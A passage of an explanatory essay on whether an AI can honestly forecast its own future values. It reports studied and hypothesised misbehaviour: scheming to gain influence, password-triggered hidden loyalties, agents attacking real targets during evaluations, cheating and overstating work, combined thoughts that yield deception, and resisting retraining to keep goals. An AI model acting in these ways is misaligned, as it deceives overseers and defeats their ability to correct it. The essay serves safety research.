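# Can an honest AI forecast its own values? How reflection, new situations and growing capability limit its self-reports

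## What it means to ask an AI how its values will develop

A self-forecast is an AI system's statement of what it will do or want in situations that have not yet arisen. Today's AI assistants are language models, programs that produce text using patterns learned from large amounts of writing, and they answer questions about their own future as fluently as questions about history or cooking. Developers would like to rely on those answers because they cannot watch a system in every situation it may face. Whether they can do so depends on whether the system is honest and whether it can know what it will do or want.

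Suppose a company has trained an assistant to be "helpful", and a researcher asks what it would do if it could change what its users want. In training, the assistant had to take people's wishes as given, so it learned to find out what they wanted and supply it. That training never distinguished between two goals that would lead to different behavior if the assistant could change those wishes. If helping means leaving people with satisfied wishes, the easiest approach is to give them wishes that are easy to satisfy. If it means serving the interests people already have, changing their wishes behind their backs defeats the purpose. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic intends for its Claude models, describes the second kind of helpfulness. It excludes merely pleasing the user and treats any influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign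 of manipulation. However, defining helpfulness this way does not guarantee that a trained model will act accordingly.

The researcher may want to know any of three things. The first is what the system believes now, such as whether it considers changing people's wishes a form of help. The second is what it would do in a described situation, such as one where it had a working tool for altering preferences. The third is what it would want after its values had changed, for instance after another round of training.

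How an AI assistant acts in a described situation depends on its disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. Researchers measure this as a rate, such as how often the assistant uses a tool in a thousand trials where the tool is available. If the assistant predicts that rate, the trials can prove it wrong. To forecast its later values, the assistant must predict both the process that will change them and where that process will end. The system that could confirm this forecast does not exist yet.

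### Lying, being mistaken, and having no fact to report

Honesty directly answers only the question about present belief. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make this precise by treating an agent's beliefs as a causal model of the world, which may differ from the true one. An answer is truthful if the variable in question really has the value stated. It is honest if the value stated is the one that the agent's own model makes most probable. In symbols, an answer y about a variable Y is honest when

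P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′,

where P is probability according to the agent's model and o is what the agent observes. The true value of Y appears nowhere in the condition. Nor does the condition demand much confidence: on a yes-or-no question, an agent that puts "no" at 51 percent is honest when it answers with a flat "no".

The assistant lies if it thinks it would probably use the preference-changing tool but says it would not. It is mistaken if it thinks it probably would not use the tool, says so, and then uses it once the tool is available. The mistaken report is still sincere, meaning that it matches what the system now believes, whether or not it is true. A lie detector would therefore not catch the mistake. *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* makes this point and uses the term "unknowingly misaligned" for AIs that will behave badly in some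 future situations and are less confident of this than their human overseers are.

There may also be no fact to report yet. If the company has not chosen the data for its next round of training, and different data would leave the assistant with different views on manipulation, then the assistant's present state contains no answer to what it will want next year. It can honestly offer only a probability, or conditional predictions such as "if you train me on this, I will probably want that". Friedl and colleagues raise a related puzzle about what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's model of the world. For their proofs, they assume this case does not arise. An assistant that replies confidently in such a case is closer to making up an answer than to getting one wrong, and a listener cannot tell this from the wording.

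Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, an agent's honest answers about a variable are true if the agent is capable enough and is in a position to guess the variable correctly. For self-forecasts, the most important condition is being in a position to guess correctly. A capable system might well meet that condition when predicting how it will act tomorrow on a familiar task, but not when predicting its values after years of change.

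### How training forms dispositions

A language model gets its dispositions in stages. In pretraining, an optimization program adjusts the model's numerical weights until it predicts the next fragment of text well across a large body of human writing. The resulting model can continue a text in the style of many different writers, kind and unkind. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples of the behavior they want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or another program scores its attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of behavior more likely. Developers can use written principles at several points in this process. An older Anthropic page, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, describes a method in which a model critiques and revises its own responses using a set of principles, and AI feedback evaluates the outputs.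 Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that Claude itself uses the current constitution to generate training material, including conversations where the document is relevant and rankings of possible responses.

Training adjusts a very large set of numbers so that some conduct becomes more likely than other conduct, but it doesn't store "helpfulness" anywhere the model could later look it up. A model trained on descriptions of its intended character can presumably recite them well, and the recitation may sound like self-knowledge. But Anthropic concedes that Claude's behavior may depart from the document describing its character, and that training may give models flawed values they are unaware of. Scoring adds another distortion, because fine-tuning on feedback may reward the appearance of correctness instead of a finished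 task (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026).

Training also covers only some situations, in some proportions. Researchers call it a distribution shift when the situations or their proportions differ in deployment. After such a shift, a system may do badly because it lacks the skill, which is usually easy to notice. In goal misgeneralization, the system keeps its skill but uses it to pursue a goal that fitted the training data but was not the intended one. *Institutional AI* (2026) retells the standard examples, which come from simple video games. Agents that had learned to reach a coin at the end of a level still ran past obstacles to the end after experimenters moved the coin. In a maze game, agents that had learned to find cheese in the upper-right corner went to that corner and ignored the cheese when it was elsewhere.

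A shift is more dangerous when the true goal and the substitute rarely recommend different behavior in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses α for the share of training situations in which the two goals recommend substantially different behavior, and β for the same share in deployment. The worrying case has α near zero and β near one. For the helpful assistant, α is close to zero because nothing it did in training could change what anyone wanted, and a tool that changes preferences would raise β.

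In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on 1,500 transcripts in which two characters answered multiple-choice questions. "Alice" answered correctly when a question was tagged "Distribution: A" and refused when it was tagged "Distribution: B"; "Bob" did the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model spoke as each character about half the time. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on A-tagged questions alone and rewarded only for correct answers, which made it speak as Alice almost always. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on A-tagged questions and fell from 40 percent to zero on B-tagged ones. The questions under the two tags were identical, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them.

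The tags are artificial, and the experimenters do not expect natural failures to look much like this. Their mathematical analysis is more relevant to the helpful assistant. It considers an idealized model whose behavior is a weighted mixture of fixed policies. Reinforcement learning eliminates every policy that earns less than the best, and among policies that tie for best, it widens any lead one had at the start. Satisfying wishes and serving interests would earn equal reward in the assistant's training. If real training works at all like this, which one came to dominate would depend on where the assistant started, and could not be determined from the reward record.

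Such a model has no past behavior in cases where the two goals diverge, and the word "helpful" describes both. Its sincere description of its goal could be accurate for every case so far and still be wrong about the next one.

### Four sources of error

The most basic reason an AI's honest self-forecast can fail is that the AI may face situations it has never met. This is a problem when a situation is new in a way that is relevant to the AI's goal, as with a preference-changing tool. Other kinds of novelty are not much of a threat. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Carlsmith imagines an AI that has behaved well with fans of other teams but has never dealt with a Miami Dolphins fan, and sees no special reason to expect its behavior to break down when it meets one.

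Reflection can make a forecast wrong even if the outside world stays the same. Here, reflection means reasoning about one's own goals and values in a way that may lead to revising or reinterpreting them. The assistant might ask itself why it should respect people's wishes, notice that advertising and habit produced many of them, and conclude that gently changing them does no harm. It might instead conclude that it has no business changing anyone's wishes. The answer it gives before this reasoning may not match either conclusion.

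Self-modification and further training change the system that made the forecast, and the effects can spread well beyond what the trainer intended. Anthropic gives the example of a model trained to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this does the person no good. Such a model might come to treat protecting itself as more important than the person's needs. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists broad misalignment caused by fine-tuning on a narrow domain among the known kinds of unintended generalization. Prediction gets even harder if the training also makes the system more capable. Carlsmith thinks it is much easier to predict whether a kind-seeming person would kill you and take your money if given the chance than to predict whether the same person would do so after taking an intelligence-enhancing drug.

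An ontological shift is a change in the basic concepts of a system's world model, after which the system must reinterpret any goal stated in the old concepts. The assistant may now represent each user as having a list of wants. A later version might distinguish passing impulses, settled judgments, and habits that the assistant's own replies helped to form. "What the user wants" could then mean any of these, so a forecast that the assistant will keep its promise not to alter it would be ambiguous, even if it seemed definite when it was made.

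Reflection, retraining and ontological shift can each cause value drift, a change over time in what a system pursues or endorses. A system's forecast of its own values can also prove wrong without any drift, when a new situation reveals a disposition it had all along.

### Why safety researchers want self-forecasts

The usual way to learn how a system behaves is to test it, but not every situation can be tested. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) observe in *Strangers to Themselves* that evaluations cover a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may meet. The gap is widest for long tasks that involve tools or several parties, because these tests are expensive to build. Other tests would be too dangerous to run. A developer may need to know whether a powerful system would turn down a real opportunity to escape human control, and the only direct test is to offer it one. Carlsmith calls this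 problem "generalization without room for mistakes". A staged opportunity avoids the danger, but a system smarter than its testers may recognize that it is staged. Some conditions can't be created yet, such as a world in which someone has cured cancer, or the same system with much greater intelligence. Fewer tests are safe as systems become more capable, since a system that is good enough at hacking might be dangerous to run at all on computers with ordinary security.

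Some prediction is still possible. Carlsmith is quite confident that his best friend would not kill him if given the chance, even though the friend has never had one. But he bases this on knowing his friend well and knowing human beings in general, and nobody has comparable experience with AI systems.

Getting a self-forecast from an AI takes only one question. Anthropic wants Claude to try to predict its own behavior accurately when asked, and its constitution lists this among Claude's safe behaviors. Blandfort and Pawar expect developers to turn to such statements in situations that evaluations can't cover, although in their own measurements direct self-reports barely correlated with behavior (0.04). Situations are untestable mostly because they involve new powers, long stretches of time or a more capable system, and an honest forecast is most likely to be wrong under those same conditions.

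### Eliciting latent knowledge

A related research problem is how to get a model to report what it already knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate it with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault by choosing actions whose predicted camera footage looks good to human judges. Some actions look good only because they tamper with the camera. A model that predicts the footage correctly must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, so the task is to train an added component, the reporter, to disclose it. The obvious method is to train the reporter on easy cases, where humans know the right answer, but its honesty may not extend to hard ones, which would be another example of goal misgeneralization. This can happen because a reporter that gives whatever answer a human judge would reach scores just as well on the easy cases. Friedl and colleagues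 prove that if the judge errs anywhere outside the training cases, a training method that does not favour any one of several equally capable agents may produce a reporter that imitates the judge, even when every judgment during training was correct.

A full solution to eliciting latent knowledge would still leave future values largely unknown, though it would be valuable because it would deal with lying and bring out any accurate self-knowledge that a model had but did not volunteer. Christiano and colleagues targeted plain facts about the outside world, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, and set these apart from claims about what the AI is "trying" to do. Friedl and colleagues use the planet Neptune as an example of a hidden fact. Astronomers inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle found it with a telescope, one degree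 from the calculated place. Neptune already had a position to find, but there is not yet a comparable fact about what the assistant's attitude to changing people's wishes will be after training that nobody has designed. A perfect reporter would pass on whatever prediction the assistant held about that attitude, even a false one, and would have nothing to disclose if the assistant held none.

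## Arguments that an AI could be sincere and wrong about its future conduct

Nobody can yet check whether a powerful AI would correctly predict something as serious as turning against its developers. The case that it might be sincerely wrong therefore rests mostly on argument, much of it in research-forum essays that use invented scenarios and guessed probabilities. An AI may fail to foresee the situations that would make it misbehave, or it may reinterpret its goals once it thinks them through. Its habits of thought, each harmless on its own, may also combine into something harmful.

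### Misalignment the AI doesn't know about

Alexa Pan's *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* (4 December 2025) is, by her own account, exploratory and speculative. She calls an AI misaligned if it pursues goals fairly coherently across contexts and behaves egregiously in some of them. Such an AI knows it is misaligned if it can confidently predict its bad behavior. Pan follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in attributing goals and knowledge to a system as a way of predicting what it will do, so neither definition requires an inner life. Her example is an assistant that behaves well until its developers hand it all their safety research, and then tries to take control. The assistant might not predict this, though developers who tested it in staged situations might.

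Pan's argument starts from claims that hold for almost any agent. An AI will meet more kinds of situations than it can list in advance. Even when it can describe a situation, it may be unable to tell how it would act without being there. Some experiences will also change its dispositions, so its conduct in one situation may depend on what it went through before. Her more contentious premise is that some of these situations will bring out egregious behavior, and she offers possibilities rather than evidence for it. An AI might decide to seize power only when it notices that it can. It might change after doing a lot of philosophy, or after learning how humans have treated AIs. Someone might have trained it to serve a secret master whenever it sees a certain password, and it might not know this until the password appears. It might also behave badly in some exotic decision problem it had never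 considered.

The password is the clearest case, because the AI's ordinary thinking never needs to refer to the hidden loyalty. The unnoticed opportunity is less convincing as an obstacle to forecasting. Pan imagines that developers have removed stories of AI takeover from the training data, so the idea rarely occurs to the AI. But a researcher who asks "would you take over if you could?" supplies the idea, so the AI would no longer be wrong merely because it had never thought of it. It could still answer wrongly, because considering an abstract possibility differs from finding a real one.

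An AI could also be aligned and sincerely predict that it wasn't. Pan recalls a speaker who compared this case to a character in the television comedy *Parks and Recreation* who expects to turn against the government someday but never does.

### Does an AI need to know its goals to be dangerous?

One might think that an AI can't do much harm before it discovers that it is misaligned. Scheming, in which an AI hides its aims in order to gain power later, seems to require an aim to hide. Pan replies that a suspicion is enough. An AI that thinks it might turn out to have some long-term goal has a reason to do well in training and gain influence now, in case the goal is real. Let p be its credence that it has such a goal, V the value of influence if it does, and c the cost of playing along if it doesn't. Playing along is worthwhile when

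pV > (1 − p)c.

If p is 5 percent, V has to be more than 19 times c. This condition is easy to meet because an AI without such a goal loses almost nothing by doing well in training. Pan compares this to a person who isn't sure whether she wants children and freezes her eggs to keep the option open.

If this reply is right, the AI is more dangerous but also less innocent. An AI that is playing along for this reason can honestly say that it doesn't know what it will want, but it can't honestly deny that it is already seeking influence. Questions about its present strategy might therefore expose it even when questions about its future goals would not.

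The idea of a sincere mistake fits better with AIs that do harm without scheming. Pan mentions AIs that pursue whatever earns reward and AIs that are collections of unplanned habits. Either kind might cheat on tasks and conceal it without being able to predict its own behavior elsewhere. Such an AI might not notice the cheating or conclude from it that it is misaligned. Separate copies of a model may not remember what the others did, and an AI could reasonably doubt that cheating on a programming task is much evidence that it would seize power.

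Another objection is that an AI too poor at introspection to know its goals would also be too weak to be a threat. Pan answers that introspection is a different skill from strategy, hacking or persuasion. She concedes that if an AI has never had the chance to investigate its own goals, this is some evidence that its developers' security measures are working.

Finally, she considers the objection that humans would catch such an AI because it would have less reason to be careful. She partly agrees, but an AI acting on the suspicion that it has long-term goals would still have a reason to be careful. Lie detectors wouldn't catch it because of its ignorance, and people reading its reasoning wouldn't find plans it hasn't made.

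### Where the estimate of 4.5 percent comes from

Pan then asks how likely it is that humans will understand a misaligned AI's goals better than the AI does, assuming that misaligned AIs exist in the near future. She lists conditions that must all hold for this to be true, each of which rules out a way the AI could learn about itself.

The first possibility, which Pan gives a 25 percent probability, is that the AI can't find out its values through privileged access to its own internal states. Early experiments have found some introspective ability, though usually in models that researchers had trained for it. Developers might not provide that training, or might train against introspection for safety reasons. But they have a growing number of ways to provide it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists an April 2026 method, "introspection adapters", for training a language model to report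 behaviors it learned in fine-tuning.

She gives a 30 percent probability to the condition that the AI can't work out its values by reflection, either by looking at its past behavior or by reasoning about what it would do. Its philosophical reasoning may lag behind skills such as programming, which are easier to score. A penalty on long reasoning could leave it little room to think about itself. Developers might also use inoculation prompting, telling a model during training that certain misbehavior is allowed and doesn't make it misaligned. That would make it harder for the AI to learn about its values from its past misbehavior.

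The remaining condition, at 60 percent, is that humans can discover the AI's goals by running experiments on it while the AI can't do the same research on itself. An AI with a large role in safety research might investigate its own goals as part of its work and withhold the results. Developers might prevent this by restricting who sees such research. Multiplying gives

0.25 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.045,

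or 4.5 percent, which Pan calls quite unlikely. She expects a higher figure for weaker AIs, and for cases where developers deliberately keep an AI uninformed.

Multiplying the figures is correct if each one assumes that the earlier conditions hold. If each is a guess about one condition on its own, multiplying them is correct only if the conditions are independent, which there is reason to doubt. An AI that is bad at introspection may well be bad at reflection too, which would raise the product. But if its goals are too tangled for it to understand, human researchers may also struggle to understand them, which would lower the product. Pan notes that assuming the problem to be hard makes it less likely that humans know the answer. The figures below illustrate these two effects; only the top row uses her estimates.

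| Assumption | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pan's figures, independent conditions | 25% × 30% × 60% | 4.5% |
| Poor introspection raises the chance of poor reflection to 60% | 25% × 60% × 60% | 9% |
| Obscure goals cut the chance that only humans can study them to 20% | 25% × 30% × 20% | 1.5% |
| Both | 25% × 60% × 20% | 3% |

Without any assumption about how the conditions are related, the three figures allow any result from zero to 25 percent.

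The estimate also leaves out cases in which the AI and its overseers are equally ignorant. Pan's definition excludes these cases because the overseers have no advantage, but the AI's honest forecast would still fail. If the conditions are independent, her first two figures imply a 7.5 percent chance that both introspection and reflection fail. The chance that a misaligned AI can't learn its own goals by any of the three routes is then between 4.5 and 7.5 percent.

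A commenter on the post raised a more serious objection to the low figure. Language models can take on different personas, and a model may shift from one to another over a long interaction. A persona might introspect accurately on its current state and still know little about the many others the model could adopt. If so, Pan's 25 percent is too low for this purpose, because good introspection wouldn't be enough. Pan agreed, but accepting this objection means giving up the first half of her definition, that a misaligned AI acts coherently across contexts.

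An AI may know its values and still mispredict its conduct because it will misjudge its circumstances. Pan has discussed two separately reported incidents in which Claude agents attacked real targets on the internet during security evaluations. The agents sometimes seemed to think that parts of their surroundings, including the people they were attacking, were simulated. Before the evaluation, such an agent could have sincerely said that it would never attack a real organization without permission. People disagree about whether the incidents show misalignment, but the forecast would have been wrong either way.

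### Reasoning upward from a task to its purpose

Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, describes an AI whose forecast fails because of its own reasoning. He imagines a near-future Claude agent, nicknamed SuperClaude, that has some long-term memory and works on long tasks about as well as a smart, focused human. He stipulates that it starts out kind and ethical and is not secretly scheming. If this agent says it intends to keep helping people, it is telling the truth about its present intentions.

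Training for long tasks favors asking what a subgoal is for, because an agent that doesn't know may waste its time or solve the wrong problem. Suppose a user asks SuperClaude to evaluate a product, and it sets itself the subgoal of separating real reviews from fakes. When it has finished, it asks why it was doing that and remembers that it was evaluating the product because the user asked. Usually it stops there and delivers the result. But the same habit could lead it to ask why it does what users ask. According to Herd, no sharp line separates a user's request from the subgoals below it.

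The agent also won't find a clear answer in a goal above the request, since training stores no top-level goal where the agent or its developers could look it up. Herd concedes that it makes little sense for an agent to question a goal if the only result would be to change it, since an agent that decides to do something else won't fetch the coffee. But the agent does have a reason to clarify a goal, because misunderstanding it makes it harder to achieve.

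While clarifying its goals, the agent may consider hypothetical cases, such as how its values would apply if it ran the world. Few of its training situations resembled that one, so there is a risk of goal misgeneralization. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes this risk for highly general AIs trained like today's most capable models. In Herd's scenario, reasoning can bring out an unintended goal before the outside world changes, and the agent's memory then makes that conclusion a lasting policy.

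Herd lists benign conclusions that SuperClaude might reach. It might decide that its goal, so far as it has one, is to follow instructions, or to be helpful, harmless and honest in the way its creators intended. But it might also interpret those same words differently. It might take "helpfulness" to mean acting on whatever text came earlier in the conversation, in which case it could supply its own goals and would not need humans. It might rank harmlessness above everything else and conclude that this justifies forcing people to be safe. It might instead put honesty first, and set out to find the truth and spread it whether or not anyone was listening. It might extend its ethics to insects or superintelligent machines and phase out humans because they are inefficient to help. Or, if its current goal is to write a research report, it might notice that letting that goal lapse risks leaving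 the report unfinished, and devote itself to the report permanently.

A list of bad possibilities doesn't show that any of them is probable. Herd, crediting Belrose and Pope, accepts that the number of conceivable goals is irrelevant if training picks out particular ones. He prefers to count only the goals that would plausibly produce the behavior seen in current models, and he suspects that the intended goal isn't more likely than all the others combined. That estimate depends on which goals a person finds plausible and how finely they divide them, and Herd calls the exercise incredibly inexact. His claim that the outcome is hard to predict has better support than his claim that it is likely to be bad.

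He also examines several reasons to hope that such reasoning won't happen or will end well:

- Training on long tasks penalizes an agent for wandering off to another goal. But the pressure fades once the agent stops wandering during training, so Herd expects it to leave barely enough restraint for those conditions. An agent under stronger pressure to question its goals in deployment might do so.
- Developers could train specifically against reasoning about top-level goals. The agent would still have to reason well about subgoals and about what users mean, and he thinks it would be hard to train one without the other.
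- Overseers could monitor the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and have a second model review any change to its goals or memory. Herd expects this to delay dangerous reasoning but not to prevent it indefinitely.
- The agent might conclude that it has no top-level goals and needs none. Herd finds this plausible but unstable, because one day its goal of the moment may be to pursue something as well as it possibly can.

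A commenter on the essay offered a better reason for hope by separating reasoning about a goal from changing it. People can question whether they want to feel thirst, but they can't decide to stop feeling it. Developers have spent an enormous amount of computing power training language models to follow instructions, so that tendency may be almost as hard to reason away. This is a reason to doubt that a model would decide to abandon instructions, but less reason to doubt that it would reinterpret them. A model could keep the urge to follow instructions and change its mind about what counts as following them, which the commenter also allows for.

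SuperClaude could try to improve its forecast by doing this reasoning now and reporting the result, but it might then adopt the conclusion it was only meant to predict. In a comment on Pan's post, Herd observed that prompting models to reason extensively about their goals during training would show the models how they might later become misaligned.

### Harmless thoughts that combine into deception

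Pan's and Herd's AIs have goals that they haven't fully understood. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares describes an AI that acts deceptively even though none of its individual ways of thinking is deceptive. Its developers have trained it to shut down any thought that leads toward deceiving them. Soares argues that this training can fail because deceptiveness isn't a simple property of thoughts. If misleading the operators would help the AI with its task, that is a fact about the world, and a good general problem-solver tends to find and use such facts.

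Training can make an AI averse to thoughts that look deceptive, but preventing it from combining general techniques, such as simplifying a problem or looking at it from another angle, would ruin it as a problem-solver. As the AI learns more of these techniques, the number of combinations grows, and some may give it the benefits of deception without triggering the aversion.

In Soares's story, an AI is planning biology experiments for a human-run laboratory. It notices a problem with the work, but whenever it thinks about the cause, the trained aversion interrupts it. Other parts of the system treat the interruptions as a malfunction, apply methods that have fixed many innocent problems, and produce a plan that misleads the humans, although no single step looked deceptive. Soares calls the story unlikely and far too specific, and expects the thoughts of real AIs to be stranger. He claims only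 that any AI powerful enough for such work will have some weakness of this kind in its particular tools and habits.

Suppose someone had asked this AI beforehand whether it would ever mislead its operators. It had no plan to mislead them, every thought of doing so had ended early, and its techniques had never produced deception. It could easily have considered "no" the most probable answer, which is all that honesty requires under the definition from Friedl and colleagues. The safety training might have made the forecast worse, because an AI has to imagine circumstances in which deception would help it to predict whether it would deceive someone, and this AI had learned to avoid imagining them.

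Soares doesn't draw this conclusion himself. When Mark Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, read a draft, he took the story to be about an AI that fails to understand the consequences of its own actions. Soares disagreed. He thinks an AI can understand its own workings and still not care about reporting them, and that making it care is the hard part. On that reading, an AI may issue a denial without caring whether it is true. The story allows for a sincere denial, but it isn't evidence that a real AI's denial would be sincere.

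The argument is strongest against honesty that works like a reflex. An accountant who cares about honest books asks whether a clever restructuring would hide a loss, even if nothing in it is labelled "fraud", and she becomes more suspicious when it conveniently solves her problem. An AI with the same attitude would use its full intelligence to check its plans, including those too abstract for a trained reflex to recognize. Soares agrees that developers could in principle avoid the problem by building an AI whose goals deception really wouldn't serve, or by understanding its thinking well enough to catch dangerous combinations as they form. He thinks both take much more skill than penalizing deceptive behavior in training.

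### Would good values survive reflection?

Whether an AI's honesty is a reflex or something it cares about may matter most when it begins to examine and change itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI will use the preferences it already has to fix whatever it regards as a flaw. If it doesn't care about human welfare, it probably doesn't wish that it did. They write that if developers have instilled some fragments of humane values, that progress "might be undone in an afternoon" when the AI reflects and finds that it would rather have other goals.

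*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* uses curiosity as its main example. An impulse to explore is a rough substitute for calculating what new information would be worth, but humans have become fond of the impulse and value it for its own sake. The paper suggests that an AI without this fondness might see curiosity as crude and replace it with the calculation, losing nothing it cared about. Before the change, the AI could truthfully have said that it was curious. The paper suggests that kindness could be lost in the same way.

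Yudkowsky and Soares also expect small differences to compound. They know people who trace their adult philosophy to one thought they had on a particular day in early childhood. These people doubt that, if something had prevented the thought that day, it would have come later or had the same effect. If a self-modifying AI is as sensitive to the order of its thoughts, it could predict its eventual values only by predicting details of its thinking that it can't yet know. Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on current models' self-reports, pointing out that language models will also claim to be hungry. When they asked ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 how it would like to be different, it listed better memory of past conversations and a better grasp of emotion.

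Yet part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument supports the view that an AI's values will be stable. They say an AI will endorse the goals it already has. An AI that wants to bake giant cheesecakes will see that wanting this leads to more giant cheesecakes, and will have no reason to stop. Similarly, an AI that wants people to flourish should see that keeping this desire helps them flourish. This is one case of the general argument that rational agents preserve their goals. Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic because they expect training to produce a mess of strange drives in which any humane ones are weak or shallow. They disagree with optimists largely about the values an AI has when it starts to reflect.

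Optimists think an AI could start with good values. Steve Byrnes's version of their case in *Foom & Doom 2* inspired Herd's picture of a thoroughly nice SuperClaude. Pretraining teaches a model what people consider good, and fine-tuning can build on that. If this produces an AI that wants to be honest and to stay honest, reflection should protect its honesty. Herd thinks Claude's understanding of ethics and apparent commitment to it might support stable alignment.

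This view has to explain why an AI would keep valuing honesty when it conflicts with something else the AI wants, such as finishing a task. An agent can want two competing things and keep both on reflection. Suppose it values an amount A of task success and an amount B of honesty, and has one unit of effort to divide between them. If its utility is A + B, it puts all its effort into whichever takes less effort to produce and may drop the other. If its utility is log A + log B, and each amount is proportional to the effort spent on it, the agent divides its effort equally. It would also refuse to delete its concern for honesty if doing so would bring B to zero, because the logarithm then falls without limit, making that outcome worse than any other under its present utility function. The example shows that such an agent is possible, but not that training produces one.

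Herd doubts that niceness in a language model resembles niceness in a person. A kind ten-year-old will probably be a kind twenty-year-old because human brains have mechanisms for empathy and social reward that keep working as the child learns and thinks. Language models lack those mechanisms, and Herd regards their values as closer to habits. He suggests comparing the model with a brilliant and highly unusual child raised in a cult, and asking whether that child would have the same values at twenty as at four. He isn't sure which comparison is better. A model's sincere account of its values may not show how deep they are, since it could give the same account whether its honesty is a habit or a deeper commitment.

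Recent behavior gives mixed evidence about whether AIs are sincere to begin with. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes models that often make their work look better than it is, particularly on large tasks that are hard to check. On very hard tasks, they commonly cheat without saying so, even when the user would obviously want to know. The article relies mostly on its author's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so it can't establish how common this is across models. It also reports that AIs sometimes stop early and give nonsensical excuses, and that it is hard to tell whether the AIs believe these excuses. If they do, the bias that led them to stop also affected their judgment about whether to stop, and an AI would have to rely on that same judgment when reflecting on its own values.

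## Formal results on goal preservation, changing concepts and predicting a more capable successor

The best theoretical reason to trust an AI's forecast of its own values is the claim that a rational agent keeps its goals. If this holds for an AI, the AI only has to know what it wants today to know what it will want next year. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When the agent is uncertain, it chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

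### Why an agent would keep its goals

Suppose an agent with utility function U could replace it with another function, V. It has to compare the two futures using U, because U is what it has when it decides:

E[U | my future self pursues U] versus E[U | my future self pursues V].

The first is normally larger, since a future self that is trying to achieve U will usually achieve more of it. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, gives the example of Gandhi, who doesn't want to kill anyone. He refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can see that he would kill people after taking it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this motive goal-content integrity. He restricts it to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. An intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns, so the argument supports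 forecasts about what the agent will ultimately want but is little help in predicting how it will pursue it.

The argument applies to bad goals as well as good ones. Yudkowsky argues that a self-improving AI would correct its weak poker or its misunderstanding of physics without anyone asking it to, but wouldn't correct a preference for paperclips. So even if an AI correctly predicts that its values won't change, that is no evidence that they are good. Paul Christiano suggested in a comment that developers could instead build a system that defers to the judgments humans would reach on reflection. Such a system might keep that aim forever and still be unable to predict what it will favor, since that depends on what the humans conclude.

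Bostrom lists several exceptions. An agent might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal so that others will trade with it, or change its goals because other agents care what they are. It might have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It might also delete part of its utility function if storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. An agent could still forecast such changes correctly. Bostrom describes someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, and predicts that they will come to value their child for its own sake.

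### Conditions that trained networks don't meet

Gandhi refuses the pill because he knows what he values, knows what the pill does, and is free to say no. A trained network may lack all three.

A network may have no definite goal to protect. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a lecture transcript, Omohundro allows that the first systems may have goals that are only implicit in an algorithm. He expects such a system to make them explicit, because later versions will modify themselves and will need to know what to preserve. But if training left the goal indefinite, as Herd argues it does in language models, writing it down means choosing among formulations that fit past behavior equally well, so the effort to protect the goal could change it. Bostrom suspects that people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems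 facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, similarly argues that an agent that can't write out exactly what it wants will struggle to guarantee that its successor pursues it.

A model is also poorly placed to foresee how training will change it. Even the trainers fail to foresee some effects of fine-tuning, and the model usually knows less about the planned training than they do. It also can't decline the training, because the developer picks the data and runs the optimization. A current assistant therefore has little say over whether training changes its goals, except through how it behaves during training.

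Some invented numbers show how much this weakens the argument. Let d be the chance that the next round of training would change something the assistant cares about, n the chance that it notices such a change coming, and b the chance that it can block a change it has noticed. Its values then survive with probability

1 − d(1 − nb).

If d and n are 50 percent and b is 20 percent, the result is 55 percent, compared with 50 percent if the assistant had no desire to keep its values. Even if the assistant very much wants to stay as it is and sincerely says so, the listener should put only a 55 percent probability on that happening.

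### What a learner can expect of its own values

Some proposed designs don't give the agent a fixed goal at all. In value learning, the agent begins unsure which utility function is right and learns from evidence, such as people's answers to its questions. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, writes C(u) for the statement that u is the correct utility function. "Correct" here means only that the agent's programming makes it the one to follow. The agent values a possible world w at

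Σ u(w) · P(C(u) | w),

where the sum runs over all the candidate functions. Each candidate counts in proportion to the probability that it is correct in that world.

Suppose the helpful assistant puts 70 percent on the view that helping means serving people's interests and 30 percent on the view that it means leaving them with satisfied wishes. It is about to consult a panel of people, and it thinks the panel is 90 percent likely to endorse the interests view if that view is correct and 20 percent likely if it isn't. The overall chance that the panel endorses the interests view is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, gives the following.

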